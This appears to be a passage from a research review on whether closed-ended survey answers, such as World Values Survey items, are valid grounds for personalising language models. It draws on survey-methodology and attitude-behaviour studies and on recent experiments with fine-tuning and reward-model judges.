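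In nearly all of these comparisons, a model predicts survey answers, which favours profiles made of survey answers. Park and colleagues acknowledge this, suggesting that surveys may do well on attitudes because "they are like predicting like". A chatbot instead has to work out which reply someone would prefer, and a person's views on obedience may predict that much less well than they predict the person's views on religion.

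Knowing more about a person's attitudes and life gave no advantage in Park and colleagues' economic games, where participants made decisions with real money at stake, such as how much to share with another person. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude's average error was 0.27 with demographics, 0.28 with interviews and 0.29 with survey answers. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. The correlation between Claude's predictions and people's actual choices fell from 0.56 with demographics to 0.45 with interviews and survey answers combined.

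People's decisions two weeks later had a correlation of 0.90 with their first ones, so the choices were not random. Training didn't solve the problem either. The trained Qwen had a slightly lower error, but only because it gave nearly everyone the same answer. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express but not how those values affect what they do when money or reputation is at stake. These results show that a profile can predict people's attitudes well and still predict their decisions badly. They are only indirect evidence about conversations, because choosing between two chatbot replies usually involves neither money nor reputation.

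Sorensen and colleagues' experiments come closer to conversations. In DICES, one of the datasets they used, 160 people judged whether chatbot conversations were toxic. Sorting these raters into two groups by value profile preserved 60% of the information in their past ratings. The groups differed mainly in how easily offensive language bothered them. Sorting the raters into four groups instead produced groups with similar demographics. A census-grounded profile would therefore miss this difference in sensitivity, and a question about the importance of religion seems unlikely to reveal it.

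PRISM, the collection of real people's conversations with language models, directly measures which replies people prefer. Sorensen and colleagues used about 8,000 choices by 1,400 people, an average of fewer than six each. Past choices seemed to help predict new ones, but there was too little data to confidently rank past choices, value profiles and demographics as predictors.

The groups that emerged from PRISM differed partly in the style of answer they preferred. One profile included a preference for simplicity, and another a preference for nuanced and comprehensive answers. A grandmother's survey answers may show that she would want her grandson to go to Mass, but not whether she wants that advice in two sentences or two pages. A few of her past choices might show which length she prefers.

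Sorensen and colleagues did not include answers to a values survey in this comparison. To find out how much such answers add, researchers would need people who have both completed the survey and chosen between replies. They would then have to predict those choices with and without the survey answers.

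## Do closed-ended survey answers measure what people want in a conversation?

Long before anyone trained a language model, social scientists compared what people tell interviewers with what they say unprompted and what they actually do. Their findings bear on an objection that applies to every survey-grounded profile, however carefully a developer builds it. Adilazuarda and colleagues raise a version of it when they cite the gap between people's attitudes and their behaviour as a reason to doubt that WVS answers can teach a model how to act in a particular task. In full, the argument runs:

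1. The options that an interviewer offers shape the answer.
2. A general attitude is a weak guide to a specific choice.
3. What people want in a conversation depends on the situation.
4. Therefore, a model that trains on survey answers learns the wrong target.

There is good evidence for the premises, but often in a weaker form than the conclusion needs.

### How the options shape the answer

In an experiment published in 1981, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked Americans what is most important for children to learn to prepare them for life, a question that closely resembles the WVS questions about children. Some people answered in their own words, and others chose from a list: to obey, to be popular, to think for themselves, to work hard or to help others. Of the people given the list, 61.5% chose thinking for themselves, while only 4.6% of those who answered in their own words gave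 an answer that fitted that option.

A developer who used the list would conclude that most Americans want independent-minded children, while one who used the open answers would hardly notice this value. It isn't obvious which would be right. A list can remind people of something they care about but didn't think to mention, or suggest something they had never considered. Open questions also take more effort to answer (Neuert, Meitinger and colleagues, 2021, *The Use of Open-ended Questions in Surveys*), so a short answer may leave out a good deal.

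Improving the list of options may not make closed answers match what people say freely. *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) describes an experiment in which Schuman and Presser asked people what they most wanted in a job. When people chose from five options, 59.1% picked important work that gives a feeling of accomplishment. When they answered freely, 21.3% mentioned anything comparable, and nearly 60% gave answers outside the five options, such as pleasant work or good conditions. Schuman and Presser then rebuilt the list from people's open answers. The new options still covered only 58% of the open answers, and the open and closed versions still produced different shares for the options they had in common.

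The format also changed the differences between groups, which matter most for steering. With the first list, men were more likely than women to value pay and advancement, but that difference disappeared when people answered in their own words.

Kalton and Schuman report indirect evidence that closed answers are sometimes more valid than open ones when the list of options is well made. But *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?* (Geer, 1991) found in an experiment that open comments do, on balance, reflect people's important concerns. Chang, Ferguson and colleagues found that Americans sounded more ambivalent about international trade in their own words than well-known closed questions had suggested. A profile built from closed answers may therefore make a person seem more decided than they are.

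Even when the list of options is the same, the result depends on whether people have to choose between them. *The Measurement of Values for Children* compares two versions of a question that the General Social Survey asked American parents in 1980. One group picked the three most important and three least important of 13 qualities. The other group rated each quality separately, from "not at all important" to "extremely important".

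The two versions produced almost the same ranking of qualities for the sample as a whole, with a rank correlation of 0.966. But they differed in how the values related to each other. When parents had to choose, obedience and good manners fell at one end of a scale, and curiosity and good judgement at the other. When they could rate everything, parents who valued qualities linked to obedience also tended to value those linked to independence, with a correlation of 0.68 between the two sets.

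*The Measurement of Values for Children* attributes this to some people's habit of rating everything highly, and favours making people choose. Parents' education, income and other characteristics explained 44% of the variation in the choices but only 27% in the ratings. Still, a parent who sincerely wants a child to be both obedient and independent can't express that by choosing. The WVS also limits people's choices, and some surveys are stricter. In a questionnaire held by ARK, a research archive in Northern Ireland, people say whether it is more important for a child to be obedient or to think for themselves.

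*PLURAL*'s pairs force a further choice because their two replies take opposite sides. A woman who picked obedience may want both obedience and the alternative, but her pairs will train a model to argue for obedience at the alternative's expense.

### Whether people have an answer to give

A more radical doubt is that many respondents have no opinion until an interviewer asks for one. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, Converse (1964) argued that large parts of the public lack meaningful beliefs even about issues that political elites have fought over for years. Such respondents choose an option out of politeness, and their choice is close to random. Social scientists call these answers *non-attitudes*.

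Converse had answers from the same people in 1956, 1958 and 1960, so he could test an extreme version of the idea, in which some people have a fixed opinion and everyone else guesses. If this is right, anyone who changed sides between the first two interviews was guessing, and that group's answers in the third interview should be unrelated to their answers in the second. The answers fitted this pattern well on one abstract question, about the roles of government and private business in housing and electric power.

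People will give opinions on subjects they know nothing about. Kalton and Schuman describe experiments in which interviewers asked about proposed laws that few respondents, if any, had heard of. About 30% gave an opinion, but the figure fell to 10% or less when interviewers explicitly offered "no opinion" as an option. WVS interviewers don't offer that option, but they mostly ask about more familiar subjects, such as obedience in children, which most parents have presumably thought about. Asking people first whether they had an opinion made much less difference on a very familiar topic.

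In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1992) explained unstable answers differently. They argued that most people have too many opinions about an issue, and that these opinions conflict. They assumed that people hold reasons for both sides of most issues, and that chance partly determines which reasons come to mind, though recent thoughts have an advantage. They also assumed that people answer by averaging the reasons that come to mind.

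A mother can give different answers in two interviews without having changed her mind. Suppose 70% of the reasons she could think of favour strict discipline. If a single reason decides her answer each time, she will give the same answer in both interviews 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). If she weighs five reasons each time, the figure rises to about 73%.

In 1987, interviewers asked Americans about government services, job guarantees and aid to black Americans, and recorded their thoughts as well as their answers. One teacher wanted more government spending because of a crisis in education. A month later, the same teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and didn't mention education. When interviewers asked people to stop and think before answering, roughly 75% voiced some conflict in their thinking.

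Earlier survey questions can influence which reasons come to mind when people answer later ones. In a Cold War experiment that Zaller and Feldman cite, 37% of Americans said they would admit communist reporters to the United States. The share was 73% among people first asked about American reporters in Russia. A respondent's profile may therefore depend partly on the order of the questions.

Over six months, only 45% to 55% of respondents gave the same answer to typical political questions, when about 30% would have done so by chance. But a preference pair depends only on which side a respondent takes. In the two examples that Zaller and Feldman print, 10% to 13% of respondents switched sides, and the rest of the change involved the middle position or "unsure". Among people who took a side both times, between a fifth and a quarter reversed it. Reversals at that rate would put many wrong labels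 in the training data, but the labels would still be far from random.

Bang and colleagues cite later researchers who attribute part of the instability to imprecise questions rather than to respondents. Zaller later wrote that his 1992 book, which developed the theory, overlooked some less conventional attitudes that are harder to shape.

The theory is also a problem for treating conversations as the better source. A choice between two chatbot replies may depend as much as a survey answer does on whatever someone has on their mind. A mother who prefers the strict reply after an argument at breakfast may prefer the lenient one by evening. If such fluctuation makes her survey answer an unreliable record of what she wants, the same is true of her choice of reply.

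### From an attitude to a choice

The classic evidence that attitudes are a poor guide to behaviour comes from the sociologist Richard LaPiere. In the early 1930s, when prejudice against Asians was common, he travelled across the United States with a Chinese couple. Only one of the 251 hotels and restaurants they visited turned them away. Six months later, he wrote to ask the businesses whether they would accept "members of the Chinese race" as guests. Of the 128 that replied, 118 said they would not.

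The letter and the visit differed in many ways. Different people may have answered the letter and worked the front desk, and the desk clerk saw a particular couple with a white companion, while the letter named only a race. *Attitudes versus actions* (Dockery and Bedeian, 1989) argues that people have misread the study. In this reading, LaPiere took a true attitude to be a tendency to act in a certain way, and he found a gap between that tendency and what a questionnaire measures. If so, the study is more a warning about questionnaires than evidence that people don't act on their attitudes.

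In 1977 the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein explained that an attitude predicts an action well when researchers measure both for the same action, object, setting and time. Andrew Davidson and James Jaccard demonstrated this in 1979. Women's attitudes to birth control in general had a correlation of only 0.08 with whether they used the pill over the next two years. Their attitudes to using the pill during those two years had a correlation of 0.57.

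In a 1995 meta-analysis of 88 studies, Stephen Kraus found an average correlation of 0.38 between attitudes and later behaviour. In the few studies that compared specific and general attitudes directly, the average was 0.54 for attitudes that matched the behaviour and 0.13 for those that didn't.

It is possible to translate these correlations into the accuracy of training labels. Suppose that half of all people would prefer a strict reply to some question and half a lenient one. A developer labels the strict reply as preferred for everyone whose attitude to obedience is above average. If attitudes and preferences both follow bell curves and have a correlation of *r*, the share of correct labels is

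$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

| Correlation | Correct labels |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.13 | 54% |
| 0.38 | 62% |
| 0.54 | 68% |

A survey answer about obedience is much more general than a choice between two replies, so on this evidence the accuracy might be nearer 54% than 68%. It may be higher, because most of the studies in this tradition concern things people do, often at some sacrifice, while preferring one piece of advice to another is closer to expressing an opinion. Still, we can't infer the correlation for chatbot replies from a meta-analysis of other behaviour.

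### A father asks about a secret

Imagine a father who has told an interviewer that obedience is an important quality in a child. A friend's mother then mentions that his fifteen-year-old daughter has been seeing a boyfriend in secret, and he asks a chatbot what to do. Each of these replies is compatible with his answer to the interviewer:

| Reply | How it fits with valuing obedience | When he might prefer it |
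|---|---|---|
| Confront her tonight and ground her for two weeks | A broken rule needs a consequence | He had clearly forbidden it, and she has lied before |
| Give her until Sunday to tell you herself | Owning up is part of learning to obey | She is usually honest, and he wants her to stay that way |
| Find out whether she is safe before you mention the rule | Her safety is what the rule was for | The boy is much older |
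| Agree on a rule with her mother first | Children obey parents who don't contradict each other | The parents are divorced, and the mother already knew |
| Say nothing for now | She hasn't disobeyed anyone | He had never told her not to date |

The father knows which of these situations he is in, but the interviewer didn't ask, so a developer who turns his answer into a preference pair has to use a language model to fill in the situation. The model would probably pair a strict reply with one that defends the daughter's privacy, and label the strict one as preferred. If the boy is 19, the father might reject both and want the reply about her safety. He may also want something that has little to do with values, such as help wording a text message.

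More survey answers would narrow the possibilities. Giving her until Sunday would look more likely if he had also picked tolerance and independence, and might look less likely if he had said that most people can't be trusted. But no plausible number of general questions would reveal whether he had already forbidden her to date.

Researchers can bring survey questions closer to a real situation by describing a specific one. *The Measurement of Values for Children* mentions a 1981 study in which adults read about a series of conflicts between parents and children and indicated how much they sided with the parent or the child. A person's answers to twenty such stories would show when they put other things ahead of obedience, which a list of qualities can't show, but the answers would still be about someone else's child.

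The father's answer is still useful in this example because it counts against replies that call obedience outdated or congratulate the daughter on defying him. It rules out more replies than his age and nationality would, but it doesn't identify the one he wants.

### Averages, samples and considered views

Defenders of survey data can reply that developers rarely need to predict one choice from one answer. When a survey covers thousands of people, random errors largely cancel out, so a country's average can stay steady even if many people would answer differently next month. Similarly, if 62% of the training labels for strict replies are correct and the mistakes are random, a model that sees thousands of pairs can still learn which kind of reply a group tends to prefer.

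Averaging over one person's choices helps too. Fishbein and Ajzen showed in 1974 that people's general attitude to religion was a poor predictor of any single religious act but a good predictor of how many such acts they performed out of a list of 100. The statistics behind this are simple. If an attitude has a correlation of *r* with each choice, and the choices have an average correlation of *ρ* with one another, its correlation with the total over *n* choices is

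$$r_n = \frac{r\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{1 + (n-1)\rho}}$$

With *r* at 0.2 and *ρ* at 0.1, the survey answer's correlation is 0.20 with a single choice, 0.46 with the total over ten choices and 0.61 with the total over a hundred. A survey answer could therefore predict fairly well how often the father would side with strict advice over a year, even if it poorly predicts the reply he wants tonight.

Averaging can't remove an error that everyone shares. If a list of answers draws many people towards "to think for themselves", asking a million people will only measure the inflated figure more precisely. Combining several questions may not help either, since they may share a format. Schuman and Presser (1977) concluded in *Question Wording as an Independent Variable in Survey Analysis* that building an index from several items doesn't adequately solve the wording problem.

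Differences between groups may remain accurate despite such errors. If the list inflates independence equally in Brazil and Japan, the gap between the two countries stays the same, and a steerable model has to reproduce that gap. Kalton and Schuman consider it often reasonable, but not always safe, to assume that errors affect groups equally. The vanishing difference between men and women in the question about jobs shows how this assumption can fail.

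Another defence of surveys is that they can include people who don't use chatbots. A survey with a *probability sample* selects people by chance from the whole population, so it can reach a 62-year-old with primary schooling who has never used a chatbot, while records of conversations contain only the preferences of people who chose to have one. The survey's wider reach is a serious advantage for a developer who wants to serve a whole country and not only its early adopters. But this advantage comes from the sampling and not from the fixed options, so researchers could also get it by asking a probability sample to choose between replies, at greater expense.

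One defence of survey answers is that a person's general view may deserve more weight than a momentary choice, because people often want to be better than their impulses. A father who believes in patience may still choose a reply that tells him his daughter is ungrateful and he is right to be furious. If he would be embarrassed by that choice the next morning, a model that followed his stated belief would arguably serve him better. Conversational preferences also have other faults, including a bias towards flattery.

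This defence holds only if people have thought through the attitudes they state, and survey respondents often haven't. Zaller and Feldman argue that people answer with whatever comes to mind as the interviewer moves through a long questionnaire. Some also use a political survey to show support for their side, or to provoke researchers they suspect of bias. A view that someone reached after weighing both sides has a claim to authority that a quick answer lacks, even if both concern general principles.

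A choice made in the moment can also be better informed than the attitude a person reported earlier. If the father abandons strictness because he has just learned that his daughter is frightened of the boy, he is still applying his principles, but to facts that the interviewer's question left out. So when attitude and choice conflict, which one to trust can depend on whether his mood or his knowledge of the situation explains the choice. The father could often settle this himself if someone showed him both and asked which he stood by.

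### How much of the objection survives

Closed-ended survey answers do measure something, because most people have real views about familiar subjects, such as raising children, and rarely reverse them within weeks. Stated attitudes can also be the right target for a model. The choices people make in conversations with chatbots aren't automatically the right standard, and people who don't use chatbots have made no such choices to learn from.

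A closed-ended survey answer doesn't settle which of many possible replies a person would prefer, so whoever turns it into a preference pair has to guess. The label on the pair then looks like a record of that person's preference when it is mostly a guess. In survey-grounded profiles, a real answer limits the guess, but the limit may be loose for a single reply to a single person. Wrong guesses do more damage when the target is an individual's preferences than when it is a population's, because many of them can cancel out across a population, provided that the questionnaire and the model that writes the replies don't bias them all in the same direction.

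## Does training on survey answers carry over to open-ended replies?

A model trained on the survey answers of devout grandmothers might learn to choose "very important" whenever a question mentions religion, yet still give a real grandmother the same advice about her grandson as it did before training. People's general attitudes only loosely predict their specific choices, but models may differ from people in this respect, so the question has to be tested on models directly. Most existing experiments don't test open-ended replies.

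### New questions in the same format

The shortest step away from the training data is another multiple-choice question. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, trained four language models on 3,229 questions from the Pew Research Center's polls of Americans. Each example combined a question with a description of one of 22 groups, such as people who live in the South. The models had to learn how the whole group's answers were distributed, so the loss was

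$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{q,g}\left[\sum_a p_H(a \mid q, g)\,\log\frac{p_H(a \mid q, g)}{p_\theta(a \mid q, g)}\right]$$

Here *p<sub>H</sub>* is the share of group *g* that chose answer *a* to question *q*, and *p<sub>θ</sub>* is the probability that the model gives that answer. The loss is zero when the two distributions match, and it rises steeply when the model gives a very low probability to an answer that many people chose. For example, an answer that 30% of a group chose adds 0.69 to the loss if the model gives it a probability of 3%. The loss therefore penalizes a model for giving everyone the majority's answer.

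Suh and colleagues tested the models on OpinionQA, whose polls covered other topics, and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey (GSS), which a different organisation runs. Their error measure is the distance that probability would have to move along the answer scale to turn the model's distribution into the real one. Confusing "very likely" with "very unlikely" therefore costs more than confusing it with "somewhat likely". These are the results for the largest model, Llama 3 70B:

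| | OpinionQA | GSS |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every option | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Best prompt, no training | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| After training | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| A fresh sample of the same respondents | 0.031 | 0.033 |

The results table implies that training reduced the four models' error by 32% to 40% on OpinionQA and 34% to 42% on the GSS, compared with the best prompt, though the paper's text gives slightly higher figures. Training also reduced the error for groups that were missing from the training data. For those groups, it closed an average of 43% of the gap between Llama 2 7B's error with prompting and the sampling error in the last row, compared with 47% for groups in the training data.

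Suh and colleagues also tested whether the model could tell groups apart by comparing one group's real answers with the model's answers for another. For example, they compared postgraduates' real answers with the model's answers for people who never finished high school. The trained model's error grew as the two education levels moved further apart, much as the gap between real groups' answers does, even though training had included only two of the six levels. The untrained model showed no such pattern. So on new survey questions, training can improve steering as well as average accuracy.

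Ziaei's results for unseen World Values Survey questions are less encouraging. As training made the most accurate model better at predicting answers, the spread of its answers fell from 64% of the human standard deviation to 50%. It kept 70% to 87% of the spread in rich Western countries but only 11% in Nigeria. Some loss is natural when a model gives its best guess for each person. But when Ziaei sampled answers at a temperature of 1, which should reveal any variety the model had learned, only 3.7% of the answers changed.

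Training on whole distributions, as Suh and colleagues did, may avoid some of this loss. But their groups were all American, and when Ziaei tried rewarding a smaller model for matching the human distribution, the training reduced the model's spread to 21%.

### From ratings to verdicts

Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) went further in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, testing whether training a model on new survey answers would change how it judges other people's conflicts. The first version of the study, *Survey-to-Behavior* (2025), covered 20 values. The current version covers ten from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, including security, achievement and conformity.

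Nie and colleagues wrote 594 statements about these values and had three models (Falcon3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B) rate each from 1 to 6. They trained a copy of each model to give a 1 to every statement about one value and its usual ratings to the rest. None of the ratings came from human respondents, so the experiment can test whether training on survey answers carries over to open-ended replies, but it can't test whether real people's answers work better than invented ones.

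Nie and colleagues also used a control that Adilazuarda and colleagues' experiments lacked. They trained another copy of the model on the same questions with the original ratings, and compared it with the models trained on changed ratings. All the models had equal practice with the format, so better instruction-following can't explain the differences between that copy and the others.

On statements that the models had not seen, ratings of the target value fell by an average of 2.3 to 2.6 points, while other ratings moved by 0.2 to 0.6. The models then judged posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one post, someone who has just got out of debt refuses to lend a struggling friend a large sum. A model that gives less weight to security should become readier to blame the person who refused. Nie and colleagues scored the change as

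$$\text{gain} = \Delta p_{\text{low}} - \Delta p_{\text{high}} + 0.5\,\Delta p_{\text{other}}$$

where Δ*p* is the change in a verdict's probability. "Low" is the verdict that fits a weak commitment to the value, "high" is the one that fits a strong commitment, and "other" is the remaining verdict. Moving ten percentage points from "high" to "low" therefore counts as a gain of 20%.

| Value that training lowered | Falcon3 | Llama 3.1 | Qwen3 |
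|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 13.7% | 19.2% | 39.6% |
| Benevolence | 3.5% | 9.0% | 14.0% |
| Conformity | −3.6% | −2.4% | −3.0% |
| Power | −0.9% | 7.4% | 5.4% |
| Security | 10.6% | 12.4% | 60.7% |
| Self-direction | 12.5% | 25.6% | 8.7% |
| Universalism | 3.6% | 8.2% | 14.6% |
| Weighted average | 5.1% | 10.6% | 18.5% |

Most of the gains are positive, so training on survey answers can also influence open-ended replies. But Qwen's average gain of 18.5% corresponds to a shift of only about nine percentage points from one verdict to the opposite one, and the average would fall to 9.5% without security.

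Training on conformity did not carry over to open-ended replies in any of the three models, even though their ratings of conformity had dropped by 1.9 to 3.1 points. This is worrying for survey-grounded profiles because conformity is the value closest to a grandmother's belief in obedience. Tradition is also close, but there were too few posts for it to appear in the main results.

Nie and colleagues traced the failure to wording. About 75% of their conformity statements contained words such as "follow", "obey" or "rules", and only 20% contained words for active goals, such as "pursue" or "support". When GPT-4o rewrote the statements as active goals, all three gains became positive but small, at 2.0% to 3.6%. Rewriting statements about other values in the opposite direction weakened their effect. For example, Qwen's gain for universalism fell from 14.6% to −11.8%.

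A questionnaire's phrasing can prevent a value from carrying over to open-ended replies, even if respondents answer sincerely. Developers can't reword a question after people have answered it, but they can describe the answers differently before training, as *PLURAL* did by turning them into scenarios.

Strengthening a value had less effect than weakening it, though a model that adapts to many people must be able to do both. When Nie and colleagues trained the models to give a value the top rating, the average shift in the intended direction was only 0.6% for Falcon, 3.6% for Llama and 2.1% for Qwen. They suggest that most ratings were already high, which left little room to raise them.

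The training method also mattered. The gains came from SFT on the ratings, whereas DPO on pairs of opposing statements produced averages of 1.1%, −3.6% and 0.3%. In *GRAVITY*, profile-based data had an advantage only with DPO. The preferred texts in that paper were short scenes, so DPO may need examples of a value in use.

In a second test, the models played text adventure games. Lowering how much the models valued achievement reduced all three models' scores, but doing the same for power had mixed effects and raised Qwen's score. The game instructions were to complete achievements and collect points, so the task closely matched the trained value of achievement.

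Neither test involved open-ended replies. Nie and colleagues calculated the probabilities of three fixed verdicts, and the games offered numbered actions. *PLURAL*'s adapters did change free-form replies, but they were trained on written advice, so this result doesn't show that training on survey answers alone would have the same effect.

Survey answers alone may not be the best training material. When Adilazuarda and colleagues trained Llama only on NormAd's everyday scenes, its average F1 score for recognising offensive texts was 38.4, compared with 29.6 after training only on survey answers. Qwen scored about 48 with either, and Gemma did slightly better with survey answers. But Llama scored only 19.6 on a test of general knowledge after training on the scenes, compared with 42.8 after training on survey answers. Adilazuarda and colleagues think the models had become worse at following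 instructions.

### Stated values and free-form advice

An older study, *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, is often relevant to claims that a model's multiple-choice answers do little to predict what it will write. Liu, Diab and Fried (2024) tested GPT-3.5 and six models from the Llama 2 generation. They asked each model questions from Pew surveys and recorded which side it took. They then asked it to write statements as a person with a particular view, such as a liberal who supports higher military spending, and GPT-4 judged which side each statement supported.

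The models wrote better for the side they had taken themselves 51.5% of the time, barely more than chance. Their survey answers explained 1.8% of the variation in how well they expressed a requested view (R² = 0.018).

This is weaker evidence against transfer than it may seem, because Liu and colleagues did not train the models on survey answers, and they measured how well a model could express a view on request, not which view it would offer unprompted. A model that could express both sides perfectly would show no relationship. The models were close to this, since 92% of their statements on political topics supported the requested view when the prompt gave no demographic group.

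The models' trouble with people whose views are unusual for their group matters more for survey-grounded profiles. On political topics, 92.5% of statements supported the requested view when it was typical of the person's group, but only 75.9% did when it was unusual. Liu and colleagues found that such people are common, with 44.5% of American liberals and conservatives holding at least one of the ten beliefs most strongly associated with the other side. Even when a profile records these combinations accurately, a model may replace some of them with the group's typical views.

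Newer studies compare a model's stated values with its choices. In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) asked seven models whether they agreed with 56 values in 132 settings, such as health in Nigeria or work in India. In a separate task, the models chose between an action that expressed the value and one that opposed it. The two responses conflicted in 14% to 19% of cases.

Shen and colleagues call the gap between models' stated values and their choices substantial, and emphasise F1 scores that ranged from 0.18 for GPT-3.5 to 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini. Those scores depend on the cases in which a model rejected a value, and 70% to 80% of responses expressed agreement. The overall match of 81% to 86% is more favourable, since two unrelated sets of responses that each contained 75% agreement would match only 62.5% of the time. Stated values therefore helped to predict choices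 in this study, although the choices were almost as explicit as the statements.

Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, used a test closer to ordinary conversation. They turned items from psychological questionnaires into 2,262 situations in which a user asks for advice and has two possible actions. They instructed 25 models to recommend one of the two in an open-ended reply, then used another model to identify which action each reply favoured.

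The models' self-reported values predicted this advice poorly. For example, models often endorsed thinking before acting and then recommended the impulsive option. Their advice also varied much less than people's choices. Even when ten human judges were evenly divided, repeated replies from the same model agreed with one another more than 91% of the time on average.

A model's answers about itself may contain little information specific to that model. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did (0.35 compared with 0.24 on the study's measure). But the paper also cites several studies in which stated values predicted behaviour in particular settings, so the evidence is mixed.

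These findings don't contradict Nie and colleagues' results, because training a model on new survey answers can change its advice even if its existing answers predict that advice poorly. Researchers can only test this by changing the model's answers and reading what it then writes, which neither Shen and colleagues nor Taubenfeld and colleagues did. The gap between a model's own stated values and its advice also matters less if the model can apply the user's values, as a steerable model must.

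### Choosing the reply that fits a profile

A *reward model* scores replies, and developers use its scores to train other models. Any errors in how it interprets a person's profile would carry over to every model trained on those scores. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested two purpose-built reward models and four general language models acting as judges.

Ghate and colleagues chose 18 World Values Survey respondents with varied combinations of values and converted each person's answers into about 200 statements. They then matched 24 survey statements with questions that real users had asked in PRISM. For each question, GPT-4o wrote two replies that leaned towards opposite answers to the survey item without mentioning it. GPT-4o also rewrote the replies in different styles, such as long or short and warm or cold, and the researchers gave each profile a set of style preferences.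 People checked a sample of the results and judged 98.6% of it valid.

A judge had to choose the reply that suited the profile, and guessing would score 50%. The best model was right 42% of the time with no profile and about 75% of the time with the full one. When the profile contained only the relevant statements, accuracy was above 99%. That figure is partly due to the design, because Ghate and colleagues kept only conversations that GPT-4.1 had judged perfectly under the same condition. Still, it shows that a capable model could use the respondent's answer to choose the right reply once someone had picked out that answer.

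The difficulty is therefore mostly in finding and using one relevant answer among 200. Step-by-step reasoning before choosing improved GPT-4.1-Mini's accuracy by 5 to 6 points when the profile included values, but did not help Llama 3.1 8B or Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The models also had default biases that could override a profile. Without a profile, they tended to choose replies that gave little importance to God and less respect to authority. When one reply matched the person's values and the other matched the person's preferred style, the models chose the style match 33 percentage points more often. This bias toward style remained when a profile contained four value statements and four style statements, so the length of the values list did not cause it.

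A grandmother who likes short, warm answers could therefore get one that tells her to let her grandson skip Mass. She might even prefer it to a long, cold reply that fits her faith, but Ghate and colleagues had no real preferences to check this against.

### Is the survey answer wrong, or does the model misuse it?

If a model chooses a reply that the grandmother dislikes, her survey answer may have matched the wrong reply, or the model may have failed to apply her answer. *EVALUESTEER* can detect only the second problem, because it counts the reply that matches the survey answer as correct. The respondents never saw the replies, so a model could score 100% and still choose replies that many of them would reject.

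A simple calculation shows how the two problems combine. Suppose there are two replies. The survey answer points to the one the person prefers with probability *v*, and the model chooses the reply that matches the survey answer with probability *m*. If the errors are independent, the model chooses the preferred reply with probability

$$P = mv + (1 - m)(1 - v)$$

The second term covers cases where the model misreads a misleading answer and gets the right reply by luck. The table uses *EVALUESTEER*'s best result of 75% for *m* and compares it with a perfect model. The lower value of *v*, 62%, is the share of correct labels implied by the average correlation between people's attitudes and their behaviour.

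| How often the survey answer points to the preferred reply | Preferred reply chosen by current best model | Preferred reply chosen by perfect model |
|---|---|---|
| 62% | 56% | 62% |
| 90% | 70% | 90% |

If survey answers are a weak guide, perfecting the model adds only six points, and a developer would do better to collect other information about people. If they are a good guide, the same improvement adds 20 points, and the model is the main obstacle.

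The experiments on trained models mostly concern *m*, and we can't estimate *v* from them. Suh and colleagues used survey answers as the correct answers, as did Ziaei, and Nie and colleagues' ratings did not come from people.
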